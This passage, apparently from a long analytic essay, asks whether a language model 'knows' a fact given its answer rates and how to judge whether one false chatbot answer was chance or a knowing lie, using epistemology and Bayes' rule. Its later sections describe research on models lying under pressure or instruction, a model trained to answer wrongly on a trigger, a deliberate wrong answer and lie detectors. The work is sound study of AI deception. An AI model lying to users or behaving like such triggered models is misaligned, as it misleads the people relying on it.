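The three models gave wrong answers about 4 to 24 percent of the facts they had known, depending on the model, dataset and setting. Even when told to be factual, they got 4 to 12 percent wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under that instruction it named the Arctic fox. It used greedy decoding, so a random draw can't have caused the mistake. The instruction may not have caused it either, because this mild setting also replaced the three solved questions with one.

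Requiring six right answers out of six is a fairly weak test of knowledge. If the answer is one token long, case A would pass in about 16 percent of runs. Some of the errors may therefore involve facts the model only narrowly favoured.

But the distinction between known and unknown facts did predict how often an instruction corrected errors. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be accurate regardless of any problems in the text, it corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2 percent of the errors on facts that the model had never got right. They left out facts that the model got right only some of the time, because the cause of an error on those facts is harder to identify. Cases A and B both involve facts of this kind.

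*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can give the right answer. It reports that these errors form a distinct group and are not just noise. Confidence in a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model never learned the right one.

### What a low rate rules out

If a model gives the right answer 2 percent of the time, an investigator can't conclude that it never learned the fact. The model might recognise the answer in a list, complete a passage that contains it, or recall it with thinking turned on. An investigator who can change the chatbot's settings can easily test all three.

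But the low rate weakens a user's claim that the model knew better. If the other 98 replies all give the same wrong answer, the user received the model's usual answer under those conditions. If the 98 wrong replies are all different, the right answer might be the most common one, but the model still gave it too rarely for any user to rely on it.

Correctly completing a Wikipedia passage is evidence that the model has encoded the fact, but it doesn't fix the user's argument, because it doesn't show that the fact influenced the reply to the user's question. The passage contains names and phrases that a short question lacks, and these can change the model's probabilities.

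Treating encoding as knowledge would also produce absurd results. About 88 percent of the facts that GPT-5 failed to know without thinking were encoded. If every false answer about an encoded fact were a knowing falsehood, most of the model's ordinary failures of recall would be lies, even though the questions gave it no reason to say anything false. To show that the model knew the answer when it replied, a user needs evidence from that conversation or from conditions close to it. The most obvious test is to ask the same question again under the same settings, but that gives the right answer only 2 percent of the time.

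## Is there a probability above which one knows?

A model that gives the right answer every time seems to know it, but one that gives it 2 percent of the time hardly seems to. Where between the two does knowing begin? Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question about people, usually asking how sure someone must be to count as believing or knowing something. Their arguments are hard to apply to a figure like 60 or 95 percent, because the figure can stand for three different things.

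A history student might give the right date in 60 percent of oral exams because she gets nervous, feel only 30 percent sure of it, and have notes that make it practically certain. Sampling a language model measures only the first kind of figure, the rate at which it states an answer. It does not measure the model's degree of belief in the answer, which philosophers call its credence, or the probability of the answer on the evidence the model has.

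### Does the rate show how sure the model is?

Researchers who read a 95 percent rate as 95 percent confidence assume that the rate equals the model's credence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call this assumption sampling faithfulness and note that work on self-consistency usually leaves it unstated. The rate and the credence need not match, because the model's answers vary when the decoder picks tokens at random, whereas a credence of 95 percent reflects uncertainty about the world.

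Researchers tested whether answer rates behave like credences by using two-step questions, such as where the director of the film *Fight Club* was born. If the prompt also says that the director was David Fincher, only one step is left, so a coherent believer should be at least as confident as before. The researchers drew 16 replies to each version from a Qwen reasoning model and took the share that gave the most common answer as its confidence. This share was lower on the easier version for 31 percent of the questions. Either the model's beliefs are incoherent or its rates don't reflect them, and the test can't show which.

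Some of that 31 percent may be sampling error. A model that gave its top answer 80 percent of the time in both versions would show a fall in about 41 percent of such comparisons, though Matta and colleagues report that many of the falls were substantial. When asked directly, the model gave probabilities for its different answers to a question. These should add up to 1, but their total was off by about 5 on average.

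In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask when repeated sampling could reveal a model's credence. One of their examples is close to case B. If a model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 independent trials, researchers infer that it is about 95 percent confident. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, they infer that it is about 40 percent confident in Fincher.

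Keeling and Street object that a user can change these counts without changing the model. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, but the user chooses the temperature and any top-p or top-k filter. Case A's rate rises from 55 to 100 percent as the temperature falls from 2 to 0, and it would be odd to say that the model becomes surer of the answer because someone changed a setting. A top-p close to 0 would make almost any model look certain. To avoid this, they suggest sampling with no filter at a temperature of 1, which Fastowski and colleagues also favour.

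Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief. The two could differ for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, for example. Models are first trained to predict text. If a quarter of the web pages about the mountain still gave 1,622 metres, a perfect predictor of web pages would give that figure a quarter of the time, even if it had also recorded that a newer survey had replaced it. It would give 1,611 metres 75 percent of the time, though its credence in that figure might be close to 100 percent.

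Later training, in which people or programs score the replies, changes the probabilities of a model's answers again. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had received more training of this kind. Agreement among samples weakly predicted which answers were right in the first model (AUROC 0.59) and did no better than chance in the second.

Keeling and Street also doubt that a credence can be read directly from token probabilities. Asked whether Fincher made the film, a model can agree with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", or it can answer "probably". It is not obvious how to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one credence. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences.

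Some newer evidence is more favourable. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's replies to new prompts. The method described highly capable models well, and predictability generally rose with capability. But Keeling and Street have in mind an inner state that causes behaviour, and a number that predicts behaviour is only indirect evidence of such a state.

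The probability of an answer on the evidence can differ from both the rate at which a model gives it and the model's credence in it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models on questions accompanied by different kinds of evidence. Irrelevant evidence made the models less confident and less accurate, although it should not have changed the probability of the answer.

### Five definitions of knowledge

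Even if an investigator could measure the credence, they would need to decide what knowledge requires. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model.

| Definition | What it requires of the model | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it, of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Consistent answers to related questions |
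| Justified true belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification | A source in the training data, or sound reasoning |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | Such a store, which nobody has identified |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | What caused the answer |
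| Useful prediction | The claim is true, and believing it mostly leads to other true beliefs on relevant matters | Mostly right answers to relevant questions |

None of the five definitions gives a threshold probability. Fierro and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives, but they don't say how high. In case A, the right answer at 60 percent is only a little ahead of a single wrong answer at 40 percent, though it would be far ahead if that 40 percent were split evenly among forty wrong answers.

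They tested the definitions on Llama 3 8B with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the claim and said that platypuses have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By the strict true-belief definition, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the justified-belief definition it did, because it could explain the classification correctly. It also knew by the useful-prediction definition, because the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is true in most cases. Counting the contradiction against the model may be unfair, since most people would say that mammals don't lay eggs and allow for exceptions. The strict definition is also very demanding, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

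Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The philosophers favoured the virtue definition, with which 62 percent of them agreed. Only 11 percent of the philosophers thought that the models of 2024 knew anything, compared with 34 percent of the computer scientists. Two people who disagree about case A may therefore agree about everything the model does and disagree only about what "know" means.

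### Belief as confidence above a threshold

Most of these definitions require belief, and one philosophical account of belief does use a number. It goes back to John Locke, and the American philosopher Richard Foley developed it in the 1990s. On the Lockean view, a person believes a claim if their confidence in it is high enough:

$$\text{S believes } p \iff c(p) \ge t$$

Here $c(p)$ is the credence and $t$ is a threshold below 1. Rothschild (2020) cites work on how people use "think" and "believe" that supports this view over the stricter view that belief requires full confidence. If the sampling rates were credences, the model would have a belief in case B but not in case A at a threshold of 0.9, and in neither case at a threshold of 0.99.

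The threshold can come from the stakes. Suppose that a true belief earns one point, a false belief costs $w$ points, and having no belief scores nothing. Believing a claim pays on average when

$$c - w(1-c) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Suppose a correct belief earns one point and withholding belief earns none. At a credence of 60 percent, believing has a positive expected score if an error loses less than 1.5 points, and at 95 percent, if it loses less than 19. The threshold would therefore be higher for a drug dosage than for a pub quiz, even for the same model with the same credence.

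Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is the best-known problem for this view. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, so a Lockean with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the Lockean also believes that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids it, but then people believe hardly anything.

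In David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. If she is 95 percent sure of each of 100 independent claims, the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so both attitudes are reasonable. If she is only 60 percent sure of each, ten claims bring the chance down to about 0.6 percent. A company that advertises what its chatbot knows and also warns that the chatbot makes mistakes is in much the same position.

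A similar puzzle arises for knowledge. Suppose the author learns that exactly one of her 100 claims is false. If she knew each of the 99 true ones, she could combine them to work out which claim was false without checking anything. She can't, so either she doesn't know all 99 or people can't always combine the things they know.

One way to keep the threshold is to accept that someone can believe each of many claims without believing all of them together. A set of beliefs that each meet a threshold $t$ can be inconsistent only if it contains at least $1/(1-t)$ beliefs, which means 20 at 0.95 but only three at 0.6. An investigator who credited a model with every belief in which it had at least 60 percent confidence would soon credit it with contradictory beliefs. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) uses such cases to work out how belief relates to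 degrees of confidence.

Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief must also be stable, meaning that its probability stays above the threshold when the believer takes into account any other claim they haven't rejected. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turns this into a score, the share of those claims that leave the belief above the threshold. A model might assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable.

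They used probes to estimate these scores for 12 open models and three kinds of statement. In a typical model, beliefs about the locations of cities had an average score of 0.88, and beliefs about the medical uses of drugs averaged 0.71. A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. When they repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more than stable ones with similar probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and kind of statement. The scores depend on the probes, which may pick up shortcuts, but the results suggest that a model can hold one answer more firmly than another even when both have a probability of 95 percent.

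Dies and colleagues used the probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and set the threshold at the lowest probability of any statement classed as true. With three classes, this threshold can be as low as a third, and it differs by model, subject and probe.

### Luck, reliability and skill

A Lockean threshold can at best determine whether a model believes something, because high confidence in a truth isn't enough for knowledge. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, most people would say that someone holding one ticket doesn't know it will lose, although the chance is 99.9999 percent. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* lists merely statistical evidence as a separate problem for the view, and courts have similar worries about verdicts based on statistics alone.

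A justified true belief can also be right by luck. In an example from Gettier (1963), Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and justified, yet he doesn't know it. Philosophers have since proposed accounts of knowledge to explain why, and these accounts treat cases A and B differently.

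According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, as Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). This seems at first to suit a language model, because anyone can measure how often its answers are true. A 95 percent rate of true answers would then be good evidence of a reliable process, and 60 percent would be poor evidence.

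Critics of reliabilism ask which process counts, a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. GPT-4o nearly always gave the right height for Mount Bartle Frere, but it was much less likely to do so after an irrelevant sentence about a bank balance. A process defined as "answering questions about Australian mountains" would have yet another rate. If the process includes the exact prompt and the seed of the random-number generator, it gives the same reply every time and is either 0 or 100 percent reliable. An investigator can measure all these rates but can't tell from them which one matters. When the complaint concerns one reply, it is probably most sensible to use the rate under conditions the user could have expected, which include an ordinary question but not a chosen seed.

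Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have each defended versions of a different condition, called safety, on which someone knows a claim only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about it. This explains the lottery case, because a slightly different draw would have made the ticket win, however improbable that was. A model that samples its answers seems to fail this condition, since a different random number could have produced a false reply. The reply is false in 40 of 100 draws in case A and in five of 100 in case B. If safety allows no nearby errors, the model doesn't know the answer even in case B.

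Whether case B really fails depends on whether the nearby error is a false belief or only a false reply. If the model's reply is its belief, the belief changes with the random number and is unsafe. If the belief is something in the weights, the random number changes only what the user reads, and the belief may be quite safe. The relevant test is then whether the model would still favour the right answer under slightly different wording or after slightly different training. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes a measure of this general kind, which estimates how credible a model's answer is from its consistency across contexts.

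Sosa later put the emphasis on skill, comparing a believer to an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). He calls a shot apt if it hits the target because it was skilful, and he takes knowledge to be belief that is true because of the believer's competence. A competent archer still misses sometimes, so five false replies in 100 don't count against the model's competence in case B, and the other 95 are probably right because of it.

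Competence also doesn't require a high success rate. A professional baseball batter who gets a hit in three out of ten attempts is very good. On this account, the guessing baseline matters as much as the success rate, so answering correctly 60 percent of the time could show a lot of competence on one question and very little on another.

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that degrees of belief, as well as full beliefs, can amount to knowledge. A forecaster can know that it will probably rain without knowing that it will rain. Likewise, the model in case A might know that the mountain is probably 1,611 metres high without knowing that it is. When it flatly states 1,622, it would then be asserting something it had no right to assert, and a hedged answer would have been better. Moss's account still requires the 60 percent to be well founded. If that figure only reflects how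 often websites repeat an old number, it's doubtful that the model knows even that the height is probably 1,611 metres.

### The student who thinks he is guessing

The definitions so far assume that knowing something involves believing it. Colin Radford challenged this in 1966 with the example of a student named Jean, who is convinced that he has never learned any English history. Jean gets many dates right when asked, including the death of Queen Elizabeth in 1603, though he feels he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it.

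The philosopher David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) therefore reports a survey of people on a university campus. In its version of the case, a student named Kate has learned the date, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes 1603 as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 percent said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37 percent said yes. Across five such stories, 77 percent attributed knowledge and 41 percent attributed belief.

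Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, answer that "belief" has two senses. Kate doesn't consciously endorse the date, but it is stored in her memory and available to her, which they call dispositional belief. Her panic only masks it, as packaging can stop a fragile glass from shattering when someone strikes it. When they reworded the surveys to bring out this sense, the results reversed. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies suggesting that people can know something without believing it, so surveys haven't settled the matter.

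An alternative is to treat knowing as an ability. Gilbert Ryle called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb, in a passage Myers-Schulz quotes in the online discussion *knowing that p without believing that p*. Someone who knows can get the answer right, while someone who believes tends to act in a certain way. A model that correctly completes the relevant Wikipedia passage but usually answers the direct question wrongly would have something like the capacity without the tendency.

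This matters when a user says a chatbot lied, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. If knowledge can exist without belief, showing that the model knew the right answer doesn't show that it believed its own statement was false. Suppose Kate had written 1613 in her panic. Rose and Schaffer could still say the right date was in her memory, but nobody would accuse her of lying.

Masking fits case B better than case A. A 95 percent rate suggests a settled disposition that an unlucky draw occasionally hides. In case A with one wrong answer, the 40 percent comes from the model's own probabilities, and the draw only selects between two answers that the model favours to similar degrees. The disposition itself therefore seems divided, unlike that of a packed glass, which is still fragile inside its packaging.

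### The sceptical argument

Someone who has followed all this may conclude that the question has no answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each answer that the model gives is a random draw.
2. Someone who knows an answer doesn't get it wrong by chance.
3. Any threshold for knowing, such as 90 percent, is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about whether the model knew.

The premises don't jointly support this conclusion. If models answer at random and knowers never fail by chance, then it is a fact that a model that sometimes fails doesn't know the answer. Only the premise about thresholds suggests that there is no fact about whether the model knows. Each premise is also weaker than it looks.

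The claim about random draws is true of nearly every chatbot reply, but a draw only selects the output and leaves the information stored in the model's weights unchanged. When Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation from a model's replies about Richard Feynman, the model learned nothing new about him. If randomness in the output were enough to rule out knowledge, a company could make its model know things by fixing the random seed.

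This answer works less well in case A, where the stored probabilities are split 60 to 40. The sceptic can say that the uncertainty is in the model and that the draw only reveals it. That may be right, but it is a reason to think this model lacks a settled answer to this question. The objection doesn't apply to a model that puts 99.9 percent on the right answer.

People sometimes get things they know wrong by chance, so the premise that knowers don't is false. Parents call one child by another's name, and a teacher who has taught a date for 20 years can write the wrong one on the board. The sceptic might reply that tiredness or distraction explains these slips, whereas nothing explains a random number. But it is hard to see why a slip caused by tiredness should be compatible with knowledge if an equally rare slip caused by noise is not.

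How often the slips happen matters, and so does what follows them. If a guide told 40 of every 100 visitors the wrong height for a mountain, people would conclude that she wasn't sure how high it was. People who misspeak also tend to correct themselves when someone asks again. An investigator can ask a model again in a new conversation, and in case B it will nearly always give the right answer. Challenging it in the same conversation is a worse test, because the false reply is then part of the input, and models may abandon right answers under pressure as well as wrong ones.

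No exact probability separates knowing from not knowing, and nothing changes between 89 and 90 percent. "Bald" and "tall" have no exact cutoffs either, yet some people are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. A model that gives the right height in every one of 1,000 replies, however the question is worded, clearly has the answer. A model that names a different height each time, and does no better when the prompt offers a choice or helpful context, clearly doesn't have it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel accept "in-between" cases of belief in people too, where someone is on the vague border between believing and not believing.

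A threshold also isn't arbitrary when it is chosen for a purpose. Under the scoring rule, it follows from the penalty for an error. Someone who penalized errors differently would choose a different threshold, which is a reason to state the purpose along with the threshold.

The sceptic is still right that no rate marks the point where knowing begins, even for a single model. Whether a model knows also depends on the guessing baseline, whether the answer survives rewording and how the wrong replies are spread. Between the clear cases, there may be no fact about whether the model knows. If the model in case A had picked up only the heights 1,611 and 1,622, with a slight preference for the newer one, someone who knew every detail of its weights could still reasonably decline to say whether it knew the height. More sampling would measure the preference more precisely but wouldn't settle whether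 the model knew.

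## Was a false answer a chance error or a knowing falsehood?

Even if a model plainly knows the height of a mountain, one false answer about it may be an accident. A pianist who plays a piece without a mistake 95 times out of 100 clearly knows it, but those performances don't show whether she hit a wrong note on purpose in one of the other five. Likewise, a high rate of correct answers is evidence of what a model can usually answer. It doesn't show what produced one particular reply, which is what an accusation of lying is about.

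Cooney and colleagues note that some earlier researchers count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tie belief to a context, which for them is everything before the reply, including the model's reasoning. Under both definitions, 95 right answers in other people's conversations are only indirect evidence of what the model believed in the disputed one.

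Models also get facts they know wrong when they have no reason to mislead, as Llama 3.1 8B did with Greenland's national animal. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models had the facts they missed in this way by altering the models' internal activations to push them towards correct answers. This removed up to 22 percent of the errors on known facts, but less than 8 percent of the errors on facts the models seemed to lack. Their paper, *HACK*, calls the errors on known facts "dishonest" because they conflict with what the model has stored. A user who accuses a model of lying means something narrower.

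### How much one false answer shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a single false answer should move an investigator. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the model was set on misleading the user in this conversation, and $C$ the hypothesis that it was answering as it does under neutral questions. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{false})}{P(C \mid \text{false})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(\text{false} \mid M)}{P(\text{false} \mid C)}$$

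The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a model trying to mislead would answer falsely 90 percent of the time. In case A, where 40 percent of neutral replies are false, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, so one false answer favours intent to mislead over chance error by 2.25 to 1. In case B, the ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1. If the investigator initially put the probability of intent to mislead at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the false answer raises it to 20 percent in case A and 67 percent in case B. A company that shows its model is right 95 percent of the time therefore also makes the one false answer look more suspicious.

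The result depends heavily on the two assumed numbers:

| Probability of misleading before the false answer | False answers if misleading | Probability afterwards, case A | Probability afterwards, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 2.2% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 12% | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | 22% | 69% |

Cutting the 90 percent figure to 50 percent lowers the result in case B from 67 to 53 percent. Keeping that figure at 90 percent but cutting the starting probability from 10 to 1 percent lowers the result to 15 percent.

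The research behind the 90 percent figure is narrow. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's hallucination rate as its share of false answers under ordinary questioning, and its lying rate as the share when it has an incentive or instruction to lie. One of its experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B, used questions chosen because the hallucination rate was below 10 percent and the lying rate above 90 percent. A model told to lie about hand-picked questions probably does so more reliably than a chatbot with some commercial reason to distort the truth. The ten models tested under pressure in MASK lied in 27 to 63 percent of its scenarios.

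Nobody has measured the starting probability for ordinary chatbot conversations, so an investigator has to argue for it from the circumstances. A figure far below 1 percent seems reasonable for a wrong height for Mount Bartle Frere, because no one gains from the error. The probability could be much higher for a shop's chatbot that denies a defect in the shop's own product, especially if the shop has instructed it to promote that product.

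The content of the false answer matters too. GPT-4o's six wrong replies about the mountain all gave 1,622 metres, so 1,622 is the answer we would expect from a chance error. Suppose the wrong replies in case A are forty different answers at 1 percent each, and one of them would profit the chatbot's operator. If a misleading model would choose that answer 90 percent of the time, receiving it favours the misleading hypothesis by 90 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 if the investigator knows only that the answer was false. The investigator should decide which answer the motive favours before looking at the reply, because almost any false answer suits some motive.

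### Who ends up complaining

If a million people ask the question in case B, about 50,000 receive a false answer, and only they have reason to complain. Each of them can truthfully say that the odds were 19 to 1 against getting a false answer by accident, but chance may still account for all 50,000 answers.

Suppose the model sets out to mislead one asker in a thousand, or 1,000 out of a million. Those 1,000 people receive about 900 false answers, while chance produces about 49,950 among everyone else. Knowing falsehoods then make up about 1.8 percent of all false answers, as shown in the table.

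Bayes' rule still works under this kind of selection, but the starting probability has to describe all conversations, including those that nobody disputes. If 10 percent of the disputed false answers in past complaints were lies, that is already the final figure for a typical complaint, and multiplying the odds by 18 would count the answer's falsehood twice.

Selection matters even more when the accusation is that the product misleads everyone who asks. If that were true, about 900,000 of the million would receive false answers, but a single complaint is practically certain whether or not it is true. The total number of false answers would easily settle the matter, but usually only the company has the logs needed to count them.

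The same problem arises on a smaller scale. A user who asks 20 unrelated questions, each with a 95 percent chance of a right answer, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false answer. A critic who keeps regenerating the reply to case B's question until it is false will need 20 tries on average. An investigator should ask how many questions the user asked and how many times they retried.

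Sometimes the person disputing an answer is the one who is wrong. A reader who trusts an old website could easily complain that a chatbot gave 1,611 metres. Suppose 1 percent of users check the answer against a wrong source, and the model is right 95 percent of the time whichever source they use. About 16 percent of the answers that look false will then be true. This is probably one reason the checking model used by Cooney and colleagues disputed so many more of the labels on supposed lies than of those on honest answers.

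### Asking the disputed question again

Anyone with the full text of the disputed conversation, the system prompt and the same model version can estimate how often the model would answer falsely there. They can run the conversation up to the false reply and sample that reply repeatedly.

Suppose that the model answers correctly in 19 of 20 replies to the neutral question and in 2 of 20 replies to the disputed prompt. The 95 percent intervals for the two rates are roughly 76 to 99 percent and 3 to 30 percent. To see how unlikely such a gap is by luck, imagine dealing the 40 replies, 21 of them correct, at random into two piles of 20. The chance that the first pile gets at least 19 of the correct ones is

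$$\frac{\binom{21}{19}\binom{19}{1} + \binom{21}{20}\binom{19}{0}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.00000003$$

or about three in 100 million. The false answer was therefore the model's usual response to that prompt, and the neutral rate of 95 percent has little to do with it. If the disputed prompt had also given 19 correct replies out of 20, an ordinary unlucky draw would be the likeliest explanation.

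Results often fall in between, and the share of false replies caused by the disputed prompt then has to be estimated. If that prompt gives 40 percent false replies and the neutral one gives 5 percent, about 5 of every 40 false replies to the disputed prompt would have occurred anyway. The prompt caused the other 35, or 88 percent, provided that it never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Twenty replies to each prompt are too few to estimate that share precisely, but a few hundred are enough.

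The comparison depends on a good neutral prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues require the smallest change that removes the pressure, and the resulting prompt must contain no competing incentive. For a pharmacy chatbot told to favour the house brand, this would mean deleting that instruction and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Another version should replace the instruction with an irrelevant one, because wording can shift a model's answers without giving it a motive. An irrelevant sentence about a bank balance was enough to lower GPT-4o's rate in the mountain example.

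### When a changed answer isn't a lie

A large shift between the neutral and the disputed prompt rules out a chance error, but it doesn't prove a knowing falsehood. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give three other explanations in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, but they argue that known falsehoods raise the same difficulties.

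The context may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so the researchers doubt that it was merely obeying an instruction and think the system prompt changed its belief about its identity. If so, its false statement was sincere. This explanation is strongest when the conversation contains a false claim presented as fact. If the user had pasted in a page saying that surveyors had restored the figure of 1,622 metres, a model that repeated it might have believed the page.

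The model may have been playing a part. In one MASK scenario, it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked several Google models how likely such prompts were in real use, most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Asking the question may itself have lowered the ratings. But a follow-up message telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always ended the act, which hadn't happened with the Qwen prompt.

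A customer can't see that a company has told its chatbot to play an enthusiastic salesman, whereas an actor's audience knows the lines are fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies. That is a sensible rule for preventing harm in such cases, but it doesn't show what the model believed, which is what the user's claim is about.

Training may also have taught the model to give the false answer by reflex in response to some cue. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It would be far less accurate with Alice than with everyone else, as in the 19-to-2 example, yet it need not represent Alice as someone to fool. They compare this with an opossum playing dead, and suggest changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour is directed at a goal. A dog that whines at the door to get into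 the garden, and keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it needs to go out, is probably repeating a learned habit. An investigator could tell the chatbot that the user already has the correct answer or will check it immediately. A model that was aiming to mislead would then have less reason to keep giving the false answer, while a reflex should continue unchanged.

These explanations can also overlap. In a test where the user claimed that a correct answer would help make a bioweapon and allowed only a one-letter reply, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. It seems to have known that the letter was wrong, but it was very unlikely to be trying to deceive the user, since it immediately explained what it had done.

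Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to how people normally work out what an animal believes. Observers can infer a dog's belief about unattended food from its actions because they know it wants to eat. A chatbot's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, systems that take actions such as editing files, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

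### Reasoning, logs and confessions

A model's reasoning, when it is readable, can be the most direct evidence of what happened. Suppose two runs both give 1,622 metres. In one, the reasoning recalls only 1,622. In the other, it recalls 1,611, notes that the user is hoping for a bigger number, and settles on 1,622. Only the second looks like a knowing falsehood. If all five false replies in case B came from runs like it, all five would be knowing falsehoods, even though the model was right 95 percent of the time. So a low error rate doesn't rule out knowing falsehood. Randomness doesn't either, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the same prompt could produce both replies that followed a misleading hint and replies that resisted it.

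Smith and colleagues accept an explicit statement of intent in the reasoning as fairly clear evidence of deception in current models, but they don't accept its absence as evidence of honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of reasoning isn't enough to find causes, and propose keeping part of the chain and resampling everything after it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this at several points in a chain and uses the sampled continuations to estimate how likely each final answer is at each point. If the right answer was 90 percent likely just before the remark about a bigger number and 10 percent likely just after it, the remark probably mattered. Macar and colleagues found that inserting edits by hand had smaller and less stable effects on a model's decisions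 than selecting continuations that the model itself had produced. Only the company could run such a test on a chatbot that hides its reasoning.

Logs can show what information the model had when it replied. If a web search returned 1,611 metres just before the reply gave 1,622, the right answer was in the context, and the neutral rate from other conversations is no longer the relevant comparison. The investigator should instead measure how often the model misreports a figure it has just received. If that happens in 0.5 percent of replies, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.9/0.005, or 180 to 1. But a second search result with the old figure would provide an innocent explanation. The logs also contain the system prompt, which may show that the company told the model what to say.

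Users often get an apology when they ask a chatbot whether it lied, but the apology is weak evidence that it did, because some models confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no hidden objective, 22 yes/no questions about its aims and training. It wrongly answered yes to four of them, including whether it had a hidden objective. On questions about four bad habits that it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, it falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. An investigator who wants to use a confession should first find out how often the same model confesses after telling the truth.

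Automatic lie detectors can be judged in the same way. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models they had trained to conceal something. Three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.50 is chance. If the best of the three is wrong equally often on both, it is about 1.9 times as likely to raise an alarm on a lie as on an honest reply. That is weaker evidence of lying than a single false answer in case A. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, which gives a ratio of about 4.6 on the same assumption, but partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

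### When the falsehood repeats

Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action is hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, so repetition ought to help distinguish them. If a model gives a false answer in five separate conversations with the same disputed prompt, and case B's rate applies to each, the likelihood ratio is 18⁵, or about 1.9 million to 1.

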